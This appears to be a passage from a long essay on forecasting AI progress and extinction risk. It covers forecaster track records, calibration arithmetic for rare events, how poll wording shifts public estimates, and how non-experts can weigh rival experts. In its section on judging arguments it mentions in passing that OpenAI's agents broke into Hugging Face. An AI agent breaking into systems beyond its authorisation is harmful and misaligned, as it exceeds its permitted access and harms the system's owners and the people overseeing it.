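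These accuracy scores include questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they could hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and beliefs about AI risk. Of the two groups, the superforecasters were more surprised by AI's progress and gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction. But two groups are too few to establish a link. The superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress also explains only part of their optimism, since their estimates stayed low even when the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070.

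The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a panel that began in 2025, when forecasters had already seen several years of rapid progress. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

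*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. On most measures, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, people who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

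METR's time horizons also grew faster than most forecasters expected. They predicted that the horizon at 80% success would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's own forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average for every group, yet AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd has a stake in the sceptics being wrong. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he does report his own failures. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three fell within the range he gave and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

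He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025, forecasters did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and he often settled halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also extrapolated on the wrong scale. When AI improves steadily, a low test score tends to double at regular intervals instead of gaining a fixed number of points, so a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw the first rise and added the same two points to 10% would predict 12% when they should predict 20%. Extrapolation therefore requires judgment about which trend to extend and on what scale.

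The largest errors were about famous mathematical problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, according to Todd. The expert panel was less sceptical, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

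On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. According to the panel's own report, LEAP (2025), the panel answered its question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, so the announcement came within a year of the survey's close. If the panel's 20% is spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, about 4% falls in that first year. One event with a 4% chance would not show that the panel was badly calibrated, but together with FrontierMath and the time horizons, it suggests that the panel expected too little progress.

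Whether a forecast has come true can depend on the exact wording of the question. The panel's question counted solutions found with substantial help from AI. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the solution as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The solution could therefore resolve the panel's question without resolving the one on Metaculus.

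Even in the months before the solution, many people close to the subject didn't expect it. An article in The Decoder that summer described the remaining Millennium problems as no more within reach for AI than for humans, though it cited an OpenAI researcher who thought more computing power might change that. By then AI had disproved a famous geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős (in May) and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (in July). Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in late July. A fair number expected AI to keep complementing human talent. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would "very shortly" surpass professional mathematicians at their present work, and was leaving to join OpenAI's safety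 team.

These surprises need not change what people expect AI to do to the world. Someone who was wrong about how AI would do on a mathematics test can still reasonably think that hospitals and factories will change slowly. In the panel's first surveys, experts gave an average 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" by 2040. The figure was 35% when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, after AI had exceeded several of the panel's other forecasts but before the Navier–Stokes result.

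### What people predicted well or too early

Some forecasts were close. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers around the start of 2025 to predict the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
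| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is impressive because the best score rose from 2% when the survey opened to 24% a few weeks later. The forecasters overestimated progress on one test and badly underestimated it on another, so they had no consistent bias on benchmarks. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting about half the actual revenue and roughly three times the actual level of public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it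 did.

These people were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would outperform humans at every task, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These beliefs do not clearly explain the group's accuracy, because those who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be chance. As in the tournament, people with either outlook scored about the same on short-range forecasts.

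*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, made bolder predictions. In it, AI companies automate their own programming and research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The figure depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. So far, the forecast has been too early but much closer than most. Nobody can yet grade its predictions about what superintelligence would do.

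Other prominent forecasts failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 public predictions. Five were settled in its September 2026 count, and only one of those, a gold medal for AI at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Among the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce.

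The ledger's one success in five seems hard to reconcile with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Part of the difference is in the scoring. The ledger counts a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its deadline, while Todd would forgive one that came true a year late. The ledger is also meant to record the loudest predictions, which are likely to be among the most exaggerated, and five cases are too few to establish anybody's hit rate. Three of its four failures concern work that people do, and a model can pass a test long before employers reorganise a job around it. Most forecasters, and Todd himself, correctly predicted that AI would not have had large effects on employment or economic output by now.

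People have also predicted when AI would match top human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when the expert panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' 2024 score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Several systems matched the superforecasters in July 2026. Good Judgment disputes that comparison, but Cowen's date now looks much better than Silver's. On this question, unlike in mathematics, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, perhaps because they know what their own work involves.

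### Why records say little about rare disasters

Even if a forecaster emerged with an excellent record on AI, that record would tell us little about whether to believe them when they put the chance of extinction at 1% rather than one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only 1% of questions.

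On a question where p is below e, the cautious forecaster's expected extra penalty under the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − e)] ≈ p ln(p/e) + e − p

Adding this up over all values of p from 0 to e gives −e²/4 + e²/2, or e²/4. With e = 0.01, the better forecaster gains an average of 0.000025 per question.

If the two answer separate sets of questions, luck hides this advantage unless they answer very many. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For that to be smaller than a gap on the order of e², N must be on the order of 1/e⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, the average gap is only e³/3, so N must be on the order of 1/e⁶, or a trillion.

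It is fairer to give both forecasters the same questions. Their scores are then identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. What remains comes almost entirely from events that happen despite a true probability below 1%. When one does, the more accurate forecaster loses an extra ln(e/p). The square of this loss, weighted by the chance p that the event happens and added up from 0 to e, is again e²/4, so the variance per question is about the same as the average gain. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the better forecaster needs an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations:

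N × e²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × e²/4)

N = 1.645² × 4/e² ≈ 108,000

The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score, so the trillion was almost entirely a result of giving the two forecasters different questions. But even 100,000 questions is impractical. Someone who answered ten a day would need 30 years. Software could answer them in an afternoon, but people would have to write 100,000 largely independent questions and find out what happened in each case. Only about 1,080 of the 108,000 questions would be about events with a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. The result would depend on those five, so even this calculation is approximate.

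A test made up entirely of rare events would be much shorter, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can detect this kind of overestimate. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen. The chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none would be fair evidence that the estimates are too high. Equally strong evidence against lower estimates would require more cases without an event, about 30,000 for estimates of 1 in 10,000 and three million for one in a million.

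The events a forecaster has predicted would also have to resemble the outcome of superintelligent AI. A forecaster might learn from dam failures and coups not to exaggerate small risks, and still have no idea how a superintelligence would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with a good record of forecasting elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. But they accept that a good record on AI milestones is a reason to trust a forecaster about later milestones, because people can observe many milestones and score the forecasts.

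Tetlock has similar doubts about using forecasting tournaments to predict extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls them misaligned with that purpose, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The known advantage of superforecasters also covers a short period. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. A forecast of extinction by 2100 extends about 27,000 days ahead.

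## What the public believes, and how wording changes the numbers

In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20% said very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% in total after rounding), while 32% said not very likely and 14% not likely at all.

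The 53% is the share of people who chose one of two phrases, neither of which stands for a number, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. A person who puts the chance at 10% might well call that "somewhat likely" when the subject is the end of humanity. The question also had no deadline and no "not sure" option. A question in the same survey about AI's overall effect on humanity did have that option, and 13% chose it. If 13% of the people on each side had chosen it here, the 53% would have been about 46%.

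Other answers in the survey show how loosely people used these phrases. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% called both likely. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least about 6% thought AI likely to destroy humanity but didn't expect a mostly negative effect. Someone could consistently call two incompatible outcomes somewhat likely by giving each a 30% chance, but few people can have worked out their answers that carefully.

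Polls with other wordings give lower figures. The table also includes results from YouGov in 2023, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Date | Question put to Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
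| Late 2024 | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Early 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| May–June 2026 | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |

Only the first two rows use the same question. Concern fell by ten points between them, while AI improved quickly. The last figure is about half the October 2025 figure. The change in wording and the switch from all adults to registered voters seem more likely explanations than fear of extinction halving in seven months.

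The Argument also asked its 3,008 voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. A quarter of the 3,008 thought AI likely to cause extinction but didn't list it. Many of them were probably expressing unease about AI more than making a forecast, since people who seriously expected it to kill their families would presumably have listed it. Some may instead think the danger is distant, or that no politician can do anything about it.

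### Fearing more and expecting less

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public seems less worried than the experts, the opposite of the other study's result. The public put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 35%, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. Human extinction caused by AI before 2050 would count as such an event, so nobody should give it a higher probability than they give the event.

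The deadline explains part of the difference. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in the 2100s can call extinction likely and still doubt there will be a major disaster by 2050. The poll also reports the share of people who chose an answer, while the panel reports a median probability. Suppose everyone who answered "somewhat likely" in the Yahoo poll meant 10%, and everyone who gave a less worried answer meant less. The median probability of extinction would then be 10%, even though 53% of respondents called it likely.

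The two samples also differ. According to *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the first results, most of the panel's 1,400 public members had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but people who willingly fill in long forecasting surveys may still think about such questions differently from the rest of the public.

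The public members also expect less progress from AI in general. They predicted less than the experts in 71% of the comparisons in the panel's first three surveys, and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, and the public thought 10%.

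The public's lower expectations of AI could explain much of the gap over disasters. The forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in 2026 most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. AI can cause such errors only where people rely on it. Someone who dislikes AI but doubts that it will be widely used should therefore give a lower probability of disaster than an enthusiast who expects it to run the power grid. The public's expectations have been less accurate so far, since it was among the groups that most underestimated recent AI progress.

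### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

Pollsters could avoid vague phrases by asking for a number, but the number depends heavily on how they ask. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director describes an experiment on this. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute recruited several hundred members of the public online. Williams describes this sample as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. The institute first asked participants for the probability of extinction as a percentage. It later showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

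| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds, beside known risks |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |

The second answer for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 166 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 280. A government might make AI safety its highest priority if it relied on the first figure, but might sensibly spend the money on road crossings instead if it relied on the second.

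The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because the Forecasting Research Institute changed both the answer format and the examples. Readers of its announcement of the tournament disagreed about which mattered more. One thought the format did, because people see odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another thought the examples did, because they drew people towards tiny numbers. That reader suggested a test that would show one group rare events as percentages and another group common events, such as rolling a five on a die, as odds. The group shown odds should give lower answers if the format caused the drop, and the group shown rare events should if the examples did.

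A follow-up by the institute suggests that the examples affect people's answers a good deal. When it removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. Karger points out that they may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have meant that the risk was very low. In the second case, people who answered "1 in 30 million" chose it mainly because it was the lowest probability on the list.

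People who call themselves optimists can also give a high probability of extinction. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she suggested maybe 15%, which is five times the median estimate of the AI experts in the tournament.

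### What this implies for experts' figures

The public's first answer for the chance of extinction from any cause was 5%, between the medians of the tournament's experts (6%) and superforecasters (1%). Karger at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything it couldn't have got from random people on the internet. But when the institute gave the public another way to answer, the 5% fell to almost zero. Agreement between public and expert percentages is therefore weak evidence that either group is right.

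The change of format may affect experts and superforecasters less than the public. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts had already formed opinions about these risks and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect much smaller than the public's could be enormous. One reader imagined that the change would lower the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group.

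The tiny figures are not necessarily correct. A 1 in 15 million chance of human extinction by 2100 is about a thousand times lower than the base rate for mammal species, even before adding the risks from nuclear weapons or AI. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but it is hard to believe that several hundred people online had established that humans are a thousand times safer. Both answers seem to depend heavily on the response format the institute used. An expert's estimate of 3% is more credible if the same expert would also say "about 1 in 33" after seeing the odds of being struck by lightning.

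### A forecast about other forecasters

Even a careful reader can misjudge what a forecast is about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of the panel's members would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. But when the institute published the panel's first report in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

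Yarrow Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the panel has 57 members. If progress is rapid, the forecaster expects 49 members to say so. If it isn't, 11 will say so anyway, because people disagree about what they have seen. The expected number is

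0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20

or 35% of the panel. The forecaster should therefore answer 35%, and a reader who took this for a probability of rapid progress would overstate the forecaster's belief by half. The calculation also works in reverse. With the same expectations about the panel, an answer of 23% would come from someone who gave rapid progress only about a 6% chance.

The best answer also depends on the scoring method. The institute penalises the square of each error, which rewards people for stating the average outcome. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the forecaster should state the median, which is 11 members, or about 19%, because slower progress is more likely.

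This arithmetic can't show what the experts believed, because many of them may have misread the question. It was three and a half pages long, including descriptions of the scenarios. One superforecaster later admitted answering the simpler question instead. The public had to answer the same three-and-a-half-page question.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the panel's votes, which anyone can count in 2030, because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". It also said the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted this because the error affected only one of 18 questions, but considered that question the most interesting. titotal proposed asking people directly how likely each scenario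 is, then asking a separate question about the panel's votes that the institute can score.

Bouchard also objected that the least advanced scenario on offer already included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that calling it "slow" may have led people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Bouchard gave even that scenario less than a 0.1% chance by 2030. The correction didn't address this objection, but the institute replied that people who expected less could still choose the scenario as the best match. On software, at least, later evidence has gone against Bouchard's doubts. In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. By November 2026, METR had found that AI had a 50% chance of success on test tasks more than three times as long.

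### What a lay answer measures

A poll that names no date and offers answers such as "somewhat likely" mostly measures attitude. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites research showing that people without technical training rely on metaphors and on cues from prominent figures to think about AI. A poll taken the week after a famous scientist's warning may therefore partly reflect the news coverage. The paper adds that experts' long-range predictions also rest on non-technical assumptions, such as how technological change usually unfolds. Hinton has attributed his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed".

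Lay answers may be more reliable about the relative size of risks than about their absolute size. In the institute's experiment, the public's median estimates for AI extinction and for extinction from all causes were both more than half a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. But the ratio between them changed little, with the AI median at 40% of the all-causes median when people used percentages and 50% when they used odds. This is only one experiment, and any people who chose the lowest number for everything would have made the two risks look more alike.

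A stable ranking of risks can still be wrong. In 2023 YouGov found at least four possible causes of extinction that concerned more Americans than AI did. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes, 55% included nuclear war, but the tournament's superforecasters and experts both considered extinction from AI at least five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Giving people a list can also affect their answers, because it reminds them of dangers they might not have thought of. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) avoided this by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the most likely causes. That method measures which dangers come to mind, not how people would rate each one after considering it.

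A survey has to name the outcome, set a date and ask for a number to get closer to a considered probability. Even then, one summary figure can hide how widely the answers vary. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A survey can also ask each person about several dates and sizes of disaster, and point out any contradictions in their answers. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an older study of 395 Americans, reports medians for extinction from any cause of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. These medians are at least roughly consistent, since a steady risk of 5% a century adds up to about 23% over five centuries. Asking for both a percentage and odds would show whether a person has a stable belief.

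Researchers can also test which question format produces the most accurate answers by asking about risks whose size is already known. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested asking people how likely someone is to die from lightning or a falling fridge, and comparing their answers with the true rates. The institute had begun a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of small probabilities, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

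Better survey questions can only bring out knowledge that people already have. In American presidential elections, asking voters who will win has often given more accurate forecasts than asking how they will vote, probably because voters know something about their friends' and neighbours' intentions. No one has similar first-hand knowledge of superintelligence. Someone who has learned to use small numbers, and can accurately state how rarely wasp stings kill, still has to rely on other people's judgment about what a superintelligence would do.

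## How a non-expert can choose between experts

Someone who can't judge the arguments about superintelligence still has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice could justifiably trust one rival expert over another without first becoming an expert. Jurors face a similar problem when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. They didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

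Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts: the arguments they exchange, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In a weaker sense, he also counts people who know the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if their own answers are wrong. Many people are experts on superintelligence in this weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that their answers are right, so a novice may be choosing between two people who are both wrong.

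### Judging the arguments

An expert's argument usually includes esoteric statements, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which anyone can. Many premises in the dispute over superintelligence are exoteric, such as that companies are racing one another or that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Experts disagree about many of the esoteric premises, such as whether training gives a model lasting goals.

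A novice can also watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers the rebuttals, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more. He warns against judging by speed or polish, because a well-coached witness is also quick and polished.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who says he is not an expert on AI, uses a similar test in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He divides the debate into layers, starting with newcomers' objections, then the common replies, then the answers to those replies. In January 2025 his main objection was that an AI couldn't want to kill everyone unless it had desires in the first place. He now puts his old objections in the first layer, and asks people who dismiss the risk for such reasons to find out how others have answered them. He remains too uncertain to argue for any particular view.

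Judging experts by how well they answer objections identifies people who know the debate, but they aren't always right. Anyone who works on a question for twenty years, even an astrologer, will have a reply to most objections. Worried researchers have written about superintelligence full time, while most sceptics have other jobs, so an argument may go unanswered only because the sceptics had less time.

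In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined because he thought live debates were confrontational and a poor way to find the truth, and he set out his arguments in an open letter instead. He objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his own argument depends only on this progress continuing past the human level. A novice can tell from this exchange that the two disagree about whether the limits Pinker describes would stop AI before it became dangerous, but not who is right.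 Pinker continued the dispute in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### Counting the experts on each side

The economist Scott Sumner wrote in 2026 about how an outsider might assess p(doom), and the commentator Richard Hanania took up the question. Hanania thinks outsiders can generally trust a consensus of experts, but that the experts on this subject can't agree on anything. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He is right that this leaves an outsider with no expert answer to adopt. But the split also suggests that the evidence doesn't clearly point to safety or to doom, since people who study AI would probably disagree less if it did.

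Even a large majority can be weak evidence. Suppose that experts X and Y both say that the danger is serious, and let H be the claim that they are right. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X says so | H) / P(X says so | not H)] × [P(Y says so | X says so, H) / P(Y says so | X says so, not H)]

If Y repeats whatever X says, the second bracket is 1, and Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong.

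Expert warnings are much stronger evidence when the experts reached them independently. Suppose a novice thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real, and each expert is twice as likely to warn if it is real as if it isn't. One warning should raise the novice's estimate to 9.5%. Ten independent warnings should raise it to 98%, but if nine of the ten only repeat the first, it should stay at 9.5%. Real experts fall somewhere between these two cases. An expert who got the idea from someone else still adds evidence if they looked for mistakes in that person's reasoning and found none.

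In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that the opinions of followers are always worthless, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to agree with Coady is that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If a follower is good at picking reliable experts, their decision to follow an expert is evidence that the expert is reliable. But a novice would then need to know whether the follower is good at this, which is much like the original problem of choosing between experts.

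### Who the relevant expert is

A credential shows that established members of a field consider someone competent in its methods. Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks. No field has established methods for predicting what superintelligence would do, so nobody has a credential in making such predictions.

Answering the question takes several skills, including building models, forecasting, analysing arguments and studying how governments and companies behave in emergencies. Few people have all of these skills.

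*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes what goes wrong when experts pass judgment outside their field. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers found no such effect. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology and climate science. Experts who discover that they are trespassing should learn the other field or become less confident.

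Experts who make claims outside their own field may have a defence if the other field contains nothing relevant, their own evidence is conclusive, or their skills transfer. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. Skills do sometimes transfer. In a classic experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light were quicker to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. But the boys were still aiming at a target in water, and moving from neural networks to international politics is a much larger change.

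In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) accuses Hinton of trespassing into fields outside his expertise. He thinks Hinton was wrong about radiologists because Hinton overlooked how much of their work isn't reading scans. Cantrill argues that any route to catastrophe passes through many fields, and notes that American transport accident investigators send teams with many specialisms for the same reason. He prefers a RAND study of extinction risk whose researchers consulted six experts on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They consulted no AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting AI's abilities.

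This was a sensible division of labour, but it limits what the study can support. RAND's experts can say what abilities an AI would need to cause extinction with a pathogen, but not whether an AI will have them in 2035. To use the study as evidence that the overall risk is low, a reader also needs a forecast of AI progress from another source.

Safety researchers go beyond their expertise when they predict how parliaments will react to a disaster, and so does Huang when he rules out the end of the world. Field found in his survey that most AI experts barely knew the concepts of AI safety, and that the ten or so safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about technical machine learning.

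Ballantyne's rule has critics. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The linguist Emily Bender similarly complains, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that news coverage of AI treats people in the industry as the experts and sidelines the industry's critics. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have a good defence more often than philosophers suppose, provided they also know how and to whom to defer.

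Ballantyne lets people investigate questions outside their field and objects only to confident answers. A rule that let only people with every relevant skill speak about superintelligence would exclude almost everyone. Ballantyne also allows conditional claims, in which an expert says what would follow if another field established something. A novice can therefore give more credit to experts who say which parts of their forecast they have taken from other fields.

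### What the experts stand to gain

Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap could arise because companies choose to study their most promising drugs, but a novice would still be wise to discount the companies' reports.

It is harder to know which way to correct for the incentives of AI companies' staff. They might exaggerate the danger to make their products seem more capable, to distract from present harms, or to encourage strict regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. They might also play it down to avoid regulation and lawsuits. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, points out that Huang, whose company sells the chips, has more reason than anyone to tell people not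 to panic.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the theory of deliberate hype is false. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Alexander also argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He includes Hinton, who worked for Google until 2023. Field's small survey somewhat supports Alexander's general point. Industry staff agreed more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (averaging 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale). If hype were the main influence, one would expect industry staff to be more worried than academics.

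Amodei already held this concern in 2013, so it can't be a sales tactic invented later, but it can't have come from anything he saw inside a leading AI company either. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI leaders talk of apocalypse because many belong to the rationalist movement, a subculture that takes rapid AI progress for granted, and not because they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Singal, who says he donates to effective altruism, replies that the oddness of a subculture is no reason to dismiss its claims. He is right about that, but Newport's point still matters to a novice deciding whether company leaders' worries are evidence beyond the published arguments.

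Safety researchers have interests too, because their jobs and grants depend on the problem being serious. Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take a job on the community's advice, and then read and write for the same forums. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also gave the field a large amount of money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building institutions outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

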